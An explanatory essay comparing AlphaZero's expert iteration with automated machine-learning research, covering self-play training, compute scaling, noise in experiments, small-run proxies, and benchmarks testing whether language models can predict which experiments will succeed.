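*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration and tested it on Hex. The tree search plans for one position at a time, and the neural network learns from those plans and generalizes to new positions.

AlphaGo Zero follows the same steps. It plays a game against itself, running 1,600 simulations to choose each move. For every position it stores $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the search's probabilities for the moves, which come from the visit counts. It also stores the final result $z$, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

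$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

AlphaZero uses the same loss, with $z = 0$ for a draw.

The term $(z-v)^2$ teaches the network to evaluate positions. If it gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player won, this term is 0.64. The term $-\boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p}$ teaches it to imitate the search, and is smallest when the policy prior $\mathbf{p}$ equals $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The last term penalises large weights, which discourages the network from memorising particular games. (This $c$ is a small constant, unrelated to the one in the search formula.)

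In the earlier example with three moves, the network gave A, B and C prior probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, although C was best. After 100 simulations, A had 16 visits, B had 2 and C had 82. If $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is each move's share of the visits, the imitation term starts at 1.98, and training can lower it to 0.53 by moving the prior to match those shares (0.16, 0.02 and 0.82). The original search needed about 30 simulations before it preferred C. With this new prior, the next search tries C first, so it can use those simulations to explore what follows C.

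Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, write that each turn of this loop improves the program by a small amount. The program improves only while the search finds better moves than the network would choose alone. If the prior for the best move is so low that the search never visits it, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ repeats the network's mistake and training reinforces that mistake. The value has a more independent check, because the rules decide who won.

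As another safeguard, AlphaGo Zero required a newly trained network to win 55 per cent of its games against the best earlier network before it could generate training games. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated a single network continually. It still won 60 games to 40 against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

### What the training curves show

The loop can start from random moves, as it did with AlphaGo Zero. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. That network predicted the moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero and was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within the first 24 hours of training.

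AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly overall, but its progress on particular skills was uneven. Human players learn very early about ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the board, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in its training. A research loop could have similar gaps and overlook something any graduate student knows.

In chess, Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero passed Stockfish after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps, about four hours into a nine-hour run. Its lead of about 100 Elo points in the final match roughly indicates how much the other 400,000 steps added. Some of that lead probably came from longer searches, since evaluations during training allowed one second per move, the match allowed one minute, and AlphaZero gained more than Stockfish from extra time.

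The 72 draws also kept AlphaZero's lead small, even though it did not lose a game. If it had won half of those 72 games, its lead would have been about 260 points.

In Go, where every game in these matches had a winner, later training added much more. After 165,000 training steps, AlphaZero passed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. By the end of training, it was somewhat stronger than the AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, which had beaten that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none. A player who wins 100 games in a row is probably at least 600 Elo points stronger, so the last three quarters of AlphaZero's training in Go added several hundred points. Chess may also leave less room for improvement, since experts believe perfect play leads to a draw. The ratings alone can't separate this possibility from the effect of draws on the rating scale.

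DeepMind also trained a larger AlphaGo Zero for much longer:

| | Three-day run | Forty-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Residual blocks in the network | 20 | 40 |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Training batches of 2,048 positions | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Final match | 100–0 against the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

AlphaGo Master was a later version that used human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

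The forty-day run played about six times as many games as the three-day run, with a network twice as deep, so it took roughly 12 times as much compute if the games and searches were equally long. Its final rating was 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. If the three-day run was at least 600 points above that AlphaGo, the extra compute added at most about 850 points.

### Why equal gains need ever more compute

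The results from Hex, Connect Four and Pentago fit a simple rule. Until play is nearly perfect, strength rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

$$R = a + b \log_{10} C,$$

where $R$ is the Elo rating, $C$ is the training compute, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each game ($b$ is about 500 in Hex and 220 in the other two). To gain $\Delta$ points, a developer has to multiply the compute by $10^{\Delta/b}$, however strong the program already is. With $b = 220$, a gain of 100 points takes 2.8 times as much compute, and five such gains take about 190 times as much.

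If the forty-day run did gain 850 points over the three-day run, and AlphaGo Zero followed this rule, training would have to last about 13 times as long for each further gain of that size. On the same hardware, a run would have to last about 530 days to gain the next 850 points, and about 19 years to gain the 850 after that.

But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a straight line on it need not mean slow progress. A 400-point lead means an expected score ratio of ten to one. Ten times as much training multiplied this ratio by nearly 20 in Hex and by about 3.5 in Connect Four. It is unclear whether progress in research behaves more like the rating or like the ratio, and we can't find out from self-play.

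People can also shift the whole curve by redesigning the network. In AlphaGo Zero, the residual layers and the shared network together added about 1,200 points with the same training games. At Hex's rate, a developer would need about 250 times as much training to gain that much without changing the design. The self-play loop didn't discover either change, because it only adjusts the weights of a network people have designed. An AI system doing machine-learning research could look for such improvements itself, which is one reason to think a research loop might do better than AlphaZero's.

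AlphaZero also did not generate training games any faster as it got stronger. The program ran 800 simulations per move throughout training, using a network of the same size, so all of the improvement was in how well it played with a fixed amount of search.

### A bounded loop and a compounding one

Suppose a laboratory can afford 640 runs a year and needs 64 runs per insight, so it gets 10 insights. Each year's results improve its predictor enough to halve the number of runs it needs per insight. The number of insights rises to 20 in the second year and 40 in the third, and reaches 640 in the seventh, when every run produces one. Until then the growth is exponential. It then stops completely, because an insight needs at least one run to confirm it. (Hex agents reached a similar floor once training had cut their search to one position per move.)

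The growth would probably slow before the seventh year. With 100 proposals to choose from, even a perfect predictor makes one selected run worth only 100 random ones, and the predictors in the earlier table fall well short of that. To sustain growth past that limit, the laboratory would need more proposals, better proposals or cheaper runs.

Cheaper runs can produce compounding growth. Suppose that the laboratory has reached one run per insight and that its next 640 insights include enough improvements in training efficiency to halve the compute each run needs. The same budget then pays for 1,280 runs a year. What happens next depends on how many insights the second halving takes. If it takes twice as many as the first, the laboratory needs another year, and it keeps halving the cost every year. If each halving takes three times as many insights as the last, the gaps get longer:

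| Insights needed for each halving | First halving | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as many as the last | 1 year | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| 2 times as many | 1 year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 times as many | 1 year | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.1 |

With a factor of 1.5, an endless series of halvings would take only four years in total. In practice, another limit would apply first, such as the time a run takes no matter how little compute it uses.

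Better selection does not determine which row the laboratory is in. If the laboratory still needed ten runs per insight, every time in the table would be ten times as long, but the times would shrink or grow in the same way. The difference can still matter a great deal, since the first five halvings in the bottom row take 13 years with perfect selection and 132 years at ten runs per insight.

The model assumes that the laboratory uses the compute it saves for more runs of the same kind. If it trains larger models instead, as laboratories usually have, each run may use as much compute as before. Self-play can't be used to estimate how quickly the halvings become harder, because the compute needed for each AlphaZero game never fell.

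### Reinforcement learning on experimental results

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Chenglei Si, Zitong Yang and colleagues trained a language model, Qwen3-30B, on the results of its own experiments. The model proposed changes to training code, and an automated system implemented and ran each one. One task was to pretrain a small language model to the lowest possible error in 25 minutes. The other was to improve a method for fine-tuning a model on mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning made the model more likely to produce proposals that scored above their batch's average. Proposals that failed to run scored zero.

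On the pretraining task, the average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds of 128 proposals. On the fine-tuning task, average accuracy rose from 25 to 34 per cent over 40 rounds of 256. The best proposal in each round did not improve over the rounds for either task.

The average scores may have risen without the ideas getting better. The unmodified code would score about 0.307 on the pretraining task, more than the average proposal scored even at the end. If every proposal that ran only matched the unmodified code, a rise from 63 to 80 per cent in the share of proposals that ran would explain the whole increase.

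The model's proposals also lost most of their variety. At the start, 51 of the 128 pretraining proposals used one of two stock ideas, swapping one normalisation layer for another or averaging the model's weights over training. By the end, 119 did. The model's written reasoning also got shorter, and the proposals with the longest reasoning had been the most likely to fail.

The reward encouraged this caution. It was the reciprocal of the error, so the best pretraining idea in the study would have earned 0.318, only slightly more than the unmodified code. It would have had to run successfully more than 96 per cent of the time to earn more on average than a safe change that did nothing. But the reward can't be the whole explanation, because accuracies on the fine-tuning task varied far more and the best proposals did not improve there either. The researchers tried showing the model earlier results,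 rewarding longer reasoning and penalising repetition, but stopped when none produced a clear gain in the early rounds.

AlphaGo had a similar problem when its self-play policy became too narrow to be a good prior for search. AlphaZero, however, trains its network to imitate a search that compares several moves from the same position and deliberately tries neglected ones. Qwen3-30B's training rewarded the model's own proposals, with no search to improve them first. The result is therefore good evidence against this training method, but much weaker evidence against expert iteration for research.

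The same team's evolutionary search gives a language model earlier results but leaves its weights unchanged. In a comparison of up to 240 runs on the pretraining task with GPT-5, the search beat the best of an equal number of independent proposals from its second batch onwards. On the fine-tuning task, the best search raised accuracy from 48.0 to 69.4 per cent over ten rounds, slightly above the 68.8 per cent achieved by the best student in a Stanford course. On pretraining, the best search cut the time needed to reach a target error from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 minutes, compared with a human record of 2.1 minutes.

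Results can therefore improve later proposals, at least for a while. Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas in later rounds, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early. More recent models might keep improving for longer. Full expert iteration would then train a model to imitate the proposals that the search found to work, which the team did not try.

### Training on predicted results

Running the experiments takes most of the compute in this kind of training. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) replaced about 90 per cent of the runs with predictions. They trained agents with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters on past Kaggle competitions, in which an agent writes and runs machine-learning code and gets a score for where its entry would have ranked. A separate copy of the same language model read each solution and predicted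 its score. The team used the remaining runs to correct the predictions, and gave real results more weight when the predictions were less accurate.

They then tested the agents on competitions left out of training. The scores are average leaderboard percentiles, where higher is better:

| Source of training rewards | 4B agent: GPU-hours | 4B agent: score | 9B agent: GPU-hours | 9B agent: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
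| No training | none | 7.3 | none | 9.6 |
| Real runs only | 883 | 15.2 | 1,174 | 18.8 |
| Predictions only | 269 | 12.9 | 330 | 16.1 |
| Corrected predictions and 10% real runs | 286 | 16.4 | 349 | 21.6 |

For both agents, training on predictions alone produced about 71 per cent of the improvement that training on real runs produced. When corrections and a few real runs were added, the agents did slightly better than those trained entirely on real runs. The same mixture did worse without the corrections.

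Although the team cut the real runs tenfold, total compute fell by a factor of only 3.1 for the smaller agent and 3.4 for the larger one, because generating solutions, predicting their results and updating the agent still took compute. Even with no real runs, compute fell by factors of only 3.3 and 3.6. A laboratory that improves its choice of experiments will reach the same limit once its other work uses most of its compute.

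Yang and colleagues also analysed how errors in the predictions affect training. If the predictions have a systematic bias of at most $B$ and random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the agent's final shortfall from the best achievable score is at most

$$\varepsilon(T) + O(B^2) + O(\sigma^2),$$

where $\varepsilon(T)$ is the usual shortfall after $T$ training steps. More training shrinks $\varepsilon(T)$ but leaves the bias term unchanged, so an agent that learns only from a biased predictor stops improving short of the best score. With the corrections, the bias term shrinks as real results accumulate. The proof assumes that training can't get stuck at a poor solution, which need not be true of large networks.

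The correction for bias can only stretch or compress the scale of predicted scores. It helps when a predictor scores every mediocre solution too high, but it never reverses the order of two solutions, and errors in that order are the ones that matter for choosing experiments. If the predictor ranks a strong solution below a weak one, the correction can at best make their scores equal.

In this study, the team trained the agent but left the predictor unchanged apart from a correction to its scores, so the threefold saving could not compound. To test for compounding, the team could retrain the predictor on each round of real results and see whether later rounds need a smaller share of real runs to train an equally good agent.

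## Game simulators and machine-learning experiments compared

AlphaZero could generate new training games for as long as its hardware ran. A model that predicts experiment results has far fewer results to learn from, and each one takes longer to get and is less certain.

The rules of chess work as a perfect simulator. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero the exact rules, and its search used them to find the position after each move, detect the end of a game and score the result. The rules also let designers list every option in advance. The network's policy has 4,672 entries, one for each of 73 kinds of movement from each of 64 squares, and the program sets the entries for illegal moves to zero. Evaluating a position took about 50 microseconds on one chip.

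One run on MLE-bench, a benchmark made from past Kaggle machine-learning competitions, can take up to 9 hours, according to *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). One of AlphaZero's chips could evaluate about 650 million positions in that time. The result of a run is also an imperfect guide to how a solution will rank, because the agent scores the solution on data it has set aside, whereas the competition uses hidden test data. When Zheng and colleagues compared pairs of solutions, the one that scored better on the agent's own data also scored better on the test data only 72.2 per cent of the time.

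Training a language model from scratch (pretraining) takes much more computing. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters on 25 text corpora. Each of the largest models, which are still small by current standards, took up to $7 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. AlphaZero's self-play used about $10^{22}$ FLOP, as much as 14 of these largest runs, and produced 3.2 trillion evaluations.

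| | Board games (chess) | Algorithm discovery | Small ML benchmarks (MLE-bench) | Large training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one evaluation | 3 billion FLOP; 50 microseconds | A fraction of a second to hours | Up to 9 hours | $7 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP at 1 billion parameters; far more at the frontier |
| Exactness | Exact rules and results | Exact for correctness; measured for speed | Own score picks the better solution 72.2% of the time | Repeated runs can differ by several accuracy points |
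| Examples for training a prior | 44 million self-play games | Millions, generated as needed | 895 solutions in one collection | 1,050 models in one collection |
| Can the options be listed? | Yes, as 4,672 encoded moves | Rarely | No | No |
| Do the rules stay fixed? | Yes | Yes for correctness; processors change | The tasks do; the methods change | No |

The number of examples is probably the hardest of these differences to overcome. Running MLE-bench 44 million times at 9 hours each would take nearly 400 million machine-hours. Zheng and colleagues paired up their 895 solutions to get 18,438 comparisons, but pairs that share a solution are not independent examples, just as positions from the same game of Go are not.

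### Algorithm discovery, the middle case

In algorithm discovery, the space of possible algorithms can be as open-ended as in research, but a computer can check whether an algorithm is correct almost as reliably as it can check who won a chess game.

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) presented AlphaTensor, a descendant of AlphaZero that searches for ways to multiply two matrices using fewer multiplications of individual numbers. For 4×4 matrices, the schoolbook method needs 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49. AlphaTensor treats the problem as a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the matrix product. Each move subtracts a simpler array, which stands for one multiplication, and the game ends when only zeros are left.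 Reaching zero proves that the algorithm is correct, and the number of moves is the number of multiplications it uses.

A move in the 4×4 case has 48 coefficients, each with five allowed values, so there are $5^{48}$, or about $3.6 \times 10^{33}$, possible moves. No program could list them all, so the network proposes a sample of moves and the search considers only those. AlphaTensor still found a method with 47 multiplications, though it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. A learned prior can therefore be useful even when there are too many options to list.

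*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, which builds short sorting routines one processor instruction at a time. These routines are easy to check, since five different items have only 120 possible orders. AlphaDev found a routine for three items that takes 17 instructions instead of 18.

Mankowitz and colleagues also compared AlphaDev with a search that makes random changes to programs and had at least as much computing and time. In the worst case, AlphaDev examined 12 million programs and the random search examined 31 trillion, about 2.6 million times as many. AlphaDev still found better programs when both started from nothing. This comparison is closer to research than a chess match is, because both searches were looking for something new. But as in chess, AlphaDev examined fewer candidates and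 used much more computing on each, so it did not save computing on anything like that scale.

AlphaEvolve comes closest to machine-learning research. In this system, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic scorer evaluates each new version, and further changes build on the best ones. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) reports that thousands of proposals were enough, whereas an earlier system, FunSearch, used millions. AlphaEvolve can also handle tests that take hours on specialised chips, while FunSearch needed tests that took no more than about 20 minutes on one processor.

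The number of proposals fell by a factor of roughly a thousand, and the prior was a language model rather than a network trained on a game. This may be the best evidence from outside games for savings of that size, but it is not a controlled comparison. Besides using stronger language models, AlphaEvolve gave them more information, let them change much more code and worked on different problems.

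AlphaEvolve produced a faster version of a low-level routine used in training Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by about 1 per cent. Engineers could test the new routine without training a model, because it computes the same thing as the old one and they only had to time it. For machine-learning problems like this, the comparison with games is fairly close.

### Seed noise

Tests of most ideas about training are noisier. Two copies of a model trained on the same data get different scores if their random starting weights and data order differ. Magnusson and colleagues trained three copies of each of their largest models and found that the standard deviation in accuracy between copies could reach 2 percentage points on most tasks.

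Suppose that two methods differ by $\delta$ on average and that repeated runs of either have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. A researcher wants a test that wrongly reports a difference between equal methods 5 per cent of the time (5 per cent significance) and detects the real difference 80 per cent of the time (80 per cent power). The number of runs she needs of each method is

$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx 15.7 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

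The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. She needs about 16 runs of each method if they differ by one standard deviation, and about 63 if they differ by half that. If the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, confirming a gain of 1 point would therefore take 126 runs in total. For a model with a billion parameters, those runs would use about $9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, nearly nine times what AlphaZero used for self-play. With three runs of each method, as in DataDecide, the smallest difference she could detect at the same significance level and power is about 4.6 points.

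AlphaZero's search does not have this problem, because the network gives a position the same value every time. Stockfish's developers do have it when they test a change to the engine, but each test game takes only about a minute of processor time.

The noise depends on what researchers measure. Accuracy on a benchmark counts only whether the model picked the right answer, while the probability it assigned to the right answer changes more smoothly. Magnusson and colleagues found that for many tasks this probability was less noisy or separated the corpora more clearly. A researcher who only wants to pick the better of two methods may also not need such strict proof. If the methods differ by one standard deviation, she will pick correctly 76 per cent of the time with one run of each, and 92 per cent with four runs of each.

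### What confirmation does to the total saving

A good prior reduces the number of ideas that researchers test, but each idea that passes still needs the same number of runs to confirm it. In the earlier example with 100 proposals and a correlation of 0.7, one selected run was worth 16 random ones. If the winning idea then needs 32 runs to confirm, the total falls from 48 runs to 33, a reduction of less than a third.

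In general, let confirmation take a share $c$ of the original compute, and let each selected run replace $k$ random ones in the rest. The total saving is

$$S = \frac{1}{c + (1-c)/k}.$$

With $c = 0.1$ and $k = 16$, this gives $1/(0.1 + 0.9/16)$, or 6.4.

| Confirmation's share of compute | Saving with 16 equivalent runs | Saving with 1,000 equivalent runs | Limit with a perfect predictor and unlimited proposals |
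|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.9 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| 10% | 6.4 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 30% | 2.9 times | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |

A thousandfold saving would require confirmation to take less than 0.1 per cent of the compute. That is plausible for a sorting routine but not for a training method whose benefit is about as large as the noise.

A laboratory could avoid this limit by relying on the prediction instead of the test. AlphaZero relies on its value network in this way, but it can tolerate some wrong values because it runs a new search for every move. If a laboratory adopts a harmful change without testing it, the change may stay in every later model.

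Testing several changes together is less risky. Suppose ten changes each improve the result by half a standard deviation and their effects add up. Confirming them one at a time takes 1,260 runs. Together they improve the result by five standard deviations, so one run with all the changes and one without are enough. This comparison does not show which changes helped, and a few harmful ones could go unnoticed. But if a predictor is right about most of the changes it recommends, the laboratory can test them in batches and confirm them with fewer runs. Batches would be less useful if the changes' effects interfered with one another.

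### How well small runs predict large ones

Laboratories already avoid most full-size tests by trying ideas on small models. Chess engines similarly use a shallow search to decide which moves a deeper search should examine first. The laboratories' savings depend on whether the best option for a small model is also the best for a large one.

Magnusson and colleagues ranked their 25 corpora by the average benchmark accuracy of models with 150 million parameters, and compared this with the ranking at 1 billion. The two rankings agreed on the order of about 80 per cent of the pairs. Eight methods of extrapolating from several sizes did no better for the same compute. A ranking at a single size cannot show that one corpus will overtake another as models grow. The observed trends crossed often, although noise makes real crossings hard to identify.

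Some tasks are much easier to predict than others. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, gave useful rankings with a hundred-thousandth of the final compute, while BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was barely predictable until the large models were partly trained. For models too small to write working code, ranking the corpora by accuracy gave an almost random order, but ranking them by the probability the models gave to correct code got about 80 per cent of pairs right. The same change did not help with two mathematics benchmarks.

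Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) extended this idea in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They showed small models solutions written by a much stronger model and measured how often the next token (a word or part of a word) was among the small model's top five guesses, giving common tokens more weight. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict the tokens in a good solution. With models of 4 million parameters, this measure ordered more than 85 per cent of pairs correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the final run's compute. Ordinary benchmark scores reached the same accuracy only when the small runs used more than a tenth of the final compute. The team chose this measure from a library of 80 after seeing the results, so it may do somewhat worse on new corpora.

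Both results came from the same models, trained with the same settings on every corpus. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that performance under fixed settings is the wrong target, because a company would tune the settings to whichever corpus it chose. They compared 23 data recipes and tuned the large models separately for each one, which took more than 20,000 training runs in all. Slightly raising the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, reversed the ranking of two versions of the same corpus.

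They explain the reversal with a single training step. If the learning rate is $\eta$, the step changes the error on held-out text by approximately

$$-\eta\,a + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 b,$$

where $a$ measures how well the training data point the model in the right direction, and $b$ measures how much a large step overshoots. Suppose corpus A has $a = 1$ and $b = 20$, and corpus B has $a = 0.8$ and $b = 4$. At a learning rate of 0.01, A reduces the error by 0.009 and B by 0.0078, so A looks better. At 0.05, A reduces it by 0.025 and B by 0.035, so B looks better.

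Wang and colleagues therefore trained the small models with learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that $a$ dominates. The rank correlation between small and large models rose from below 0.75 to above 0.92. With the usual learning rates, even the best of the small models' few top-ranked recipes could have a validation loss more than 0.25 higher than that of the true best recipe. If loss is in its usual units, a gap of 0.25 means that the model gives the correct next token about 22 per cent less probability on average.

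These results can be put on the same scale as the earlier predictors. If two sets of scores are jointly Gaussian with correlation $r$, they agree on the order of a random pair with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(r)/\pi$. Getting 80 per cent of pairs right therefore corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.81, and a similar formula converts rank correlations. Here an equivalent run is one full-size run on a randomly chosen corpus:

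| Small runs | Agreement with the larger models | Equivalent full-size runs |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters, benchmark accuracy (Magnusson and colleagues) | about 80% of pairs | 11, from 25 corpora |
| 4 million parameters, stronger model's solutions (Patel and colleagues) | above 85% of pairs | at least 15, from 25 corpora |
| 70 to 125 million parameters, usual learning rates (Wang and colleagues) | rank correlation below 0.75 | fewer than 9, from 23 recipes |
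| The same models, very low learning rates (Wang and colleagues) | rank correlation above 0.92 | about 17 or more, from 23 recipes |

In DataDecide, a small run with 150 million parameters takes about 2 per cent of the compute of a full run with a billion, so small runs on all 25 corpora take about as much compute as half a full run. Adding a full run on the chosen corpus brings the total to about 1.5 full runs. Finding an equally good corpus by training full-size models on random ones would take 11, so the small runs reduce compute about sevenfold. Laboratories already use small runs this way, so a new predictor would have to improve on them. Measuring its saving against random full-size runs would overstate what it adds.

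The results also help answer the earlier question of how much depth research has. When small runs rank 80 to 85 per cent of pairs correctly, a researcher choosing data gets useful feedback after every decision, so she faces a series of single choices rather than a long plan. Some of the errors probably do little harm. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes that rankings are more likely to change with scale when scores are close together or noisy, and choosing the worse of two nearly equal corpora makes little difference.

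However, all of these comparisons concern training data and stop at about a billion parameters. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) aims to predict the performance of models of up to 32 billion parameters from models of 1 billion. Its method, rBridge, had been the best on DataDecide before the work of Patel and colleagues, but when they used it to rank 18 existing models on difficult reasoning tests, the rank correlation was only 0.33, compared with 0.81 for their own combined measures. Ranking existing models is a different task from predicting what happens when a model grows, but the result shows that a measure that works for one kind of decision may not work for another.

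*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that researchers also can't tell from small runs alone whether small runs are reliable, and concludes that they have to check with larger ones. Some settings are known to change with model size. The best learning rate, for example, usually falls as models grow. Every laboratory therefore needs some large runs to learn which small ones to trust, and the compute for them should come from the share set aside for confirmation.

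Stopping large runs early is another way to save compute. Patel and colleagues used the first 80,000 training steps of a model with 7 billion parameters to predict its accuracy after 1.4 million steps. Their typical error was 2.4 percentage points, less than half the error of predictions based on the model's loss or on compute alone. That is accurate enough for deciding to abandon a run that is going badly, but not for choosing between two methods whose accuracy differs by one percentage point.

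### When thinking is cheaper than testing

Games are the easier case because their tests take little computing and give exact answers. But research has the advantage that thinking about an experiment may take far less computing than running it. AlphaZero did more computing than Stockfish even at equal strength, because it used a large network to avoid positions that Stockfish could examine with very little computing.

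By the rule of thumb that Magnusson and colleagues use, training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of text. Running a trained model takes about a third of that. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token would therefore take about $2 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP to read and write 10,000 tokens about one proposal, and $2 \times 10^{17}$ to study 100 proposals. One of the billion-parameter runs takes 3,500 times as much. If the model's choice is worth 16 random runs, the laboratory saves 15 runs, and choosing takes 0.03 per cent of the compute of a single run.

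For the smallest models in DataDecide the calculation comes out the other way. Training 4 million parameters on 400 million tokens takes about $10^{16}$ FLOP, so studying 100 proposals takes as much compute as about 20 runs and saves only 15. The laboratory would do better to skip the thinking and run more tests. In general, if studying one proposal costs $h$ and running one costs $R$, choosing from $M$ proposals pays off when

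$$Mh < (k-1)R.$$

With 100 proposals and 16 equivalent runs, the laboratory can use up to 15 per cent of a run's compute to study each proposal. That is ample for large runs and enough even for an MLE-bench run, because a language model takes seconds to make a comparison that would otherwise take hours.

This advantage will probably grow if the largest runs keep getting more expensive. It removes the objection that learned judgement let AlphaZero search fewer positions but didn't reduce the computing it used. It doesn't improve the judgement itself, though, and thinking longer about a proposal can't make up for experiments that nobody has run.

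### Taste as something that wears out

Some people doubt that a laboratory could use better taste to run far fewer experiments, because taste comes from experiments. They argue that compute and taste multiply, since doubling compute allows twice as many experiments and doubling taste makes each one twice as likely to be useful. Researchers build taste by seeing how experiments turn out, and lose it as they forget and as the field moves on to questions where old intuitions no longer apply. Without more experiments, taste can improve only if researchers learn more from each one, which is difficult for teams that are already very good.

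In a simple model, a laboratory loses 30 per cent of its taste each year and gains new taste in proportion to the number of experiments it runs, with 1,000 experiments a year just enough to keep its taste constant. A new tool then makes its choice of experiments ten times better, so the laboratory cuts back to 100 a year. At first it gets as many insights as before. But its taste falls to 73 per cent of the original level after one year, 25 per cent after five, and 10 per cent in the long run, and its output of insights falls too. If the laboratory had used the tool and kept running 1,000 experiments a year, its taste would have stayed constant and its output would have risen tenfold.

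The model is probably too pessimistic because it treats taste as directly proportional to the number of experiments. People usually learn less from the thousandth example than from the tenth. If taste grew with the square root of the number of experiments, the same cut would eventually leave the laboratory with 32 per cent of its taste instead of 10 per cent. A laboratory may also learn more from well-chosen experiments than from random ones, though it will learn little about its own mistakes if it runs only those it expects to succeed. Some principles of good experimentation carry over from one field to another, so not all taste goes out of date.

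AI systems could also learn from far more experiments than a researcher, who remembers her own projects and what colleagues tell her. A model could train on the records of every run in a company, and every copy of it would have the same experience. This could greatly improve its research taste without any new experiments, but the gain from old records comes only once. After that, the model would depend on new results as people do, unless it also learned more from each result than people do.

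If a predictor helps researchers make discoveries twice as fast, its training data also goes out of date twice as fast. A laboratory could measure how quickly this happens by training a predictor on results up to a certain date and checking its accuracy on experiments from each later month.

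## Prediction tests: can a model tell which experiment will work?

Learned judgement can save experiments only if it can pick out the better ones before anyone runs them. Researchers test whether a language model can do this by hiding the results of finished work and asking the model to predict them. In some tests, the model predicts which of two papers attracted more citations. In others, it predicts what score a particular change to a program will get, which is much closer to what a laboratory needs to know.

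### Citations and preferences

The benchmark *TastyBench* ranks 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gathered citations in their first 15 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and some weaker models compared short summaries of the papers two at a time, which produced a ranking for each model. All of them did about equally badly. Even when Gemini 2.5 Pro was given each paper's full introduction and methods section, which often discuss the results, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.525 with the citation ranking.

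This is weak evidence about choosing experiments, because citations also depend on who wrote a paper and how much compute they had. Every paper had at least 20 citations, so the sample left out clear failures. Nobody measured how well human researchers do at the same task.

Anthropic's TASTE benchmark has 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, which Claude Opus 4.6 generated and experienced researchers rated. Other researchers agree with the resulting labels about 77 per cent of the time. A model that scores well on TASTE usually picks the proposals that these researchers preferred, but the labels are based on the researchers' ratings rather than on experimental results.

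### Pairs of published ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could predict real experimental results. Given two methods that the same conference paper had compared, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, a model had to predict which one won on more of the paper's benchmarks. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after the training cutoff of GPT-4.1, the main model.

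The model was given each pair in both orders, and a prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the winner both times. Under this rule, a model that guesses at random each time scores 25 per cent on average, and one that guesses once per pair and keeps that choice in both orders scores 50. GPT-4.1 scored 51.9 per cent. After training on 6,000 other pairs, and with a tool for finding related papers, it scored 77 per cent.

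Published pairs may be easier to predict than they seem, because authors usually publish a method that beat the alternatives, and a model could learn to recognise which description sounds like a paper's own contribution. Wen and colleagues tested for such shortcuts using 289 superficial features, such as how specialised an idea was. The model averaged 81.3 per cent on pairs where the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5 per cent on the rest. Its predictions therefore depended partly on such features, or on something correlated with them, but it still did fairly well when the features pointed to the wrong answer.

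The study also has a human comparison. Twenty-five researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics, made predictions for 45 of the harder pairs, taking about nine minutes over each. The results were:

| Predictor | Correct | Pairs out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five researchers | 48.9% | 22 |
| Best researcher on each topic, chosen afterwards | 60.0% | 27 |
| Trained GPT-4.1 with paper search | 64.4% | 29 |

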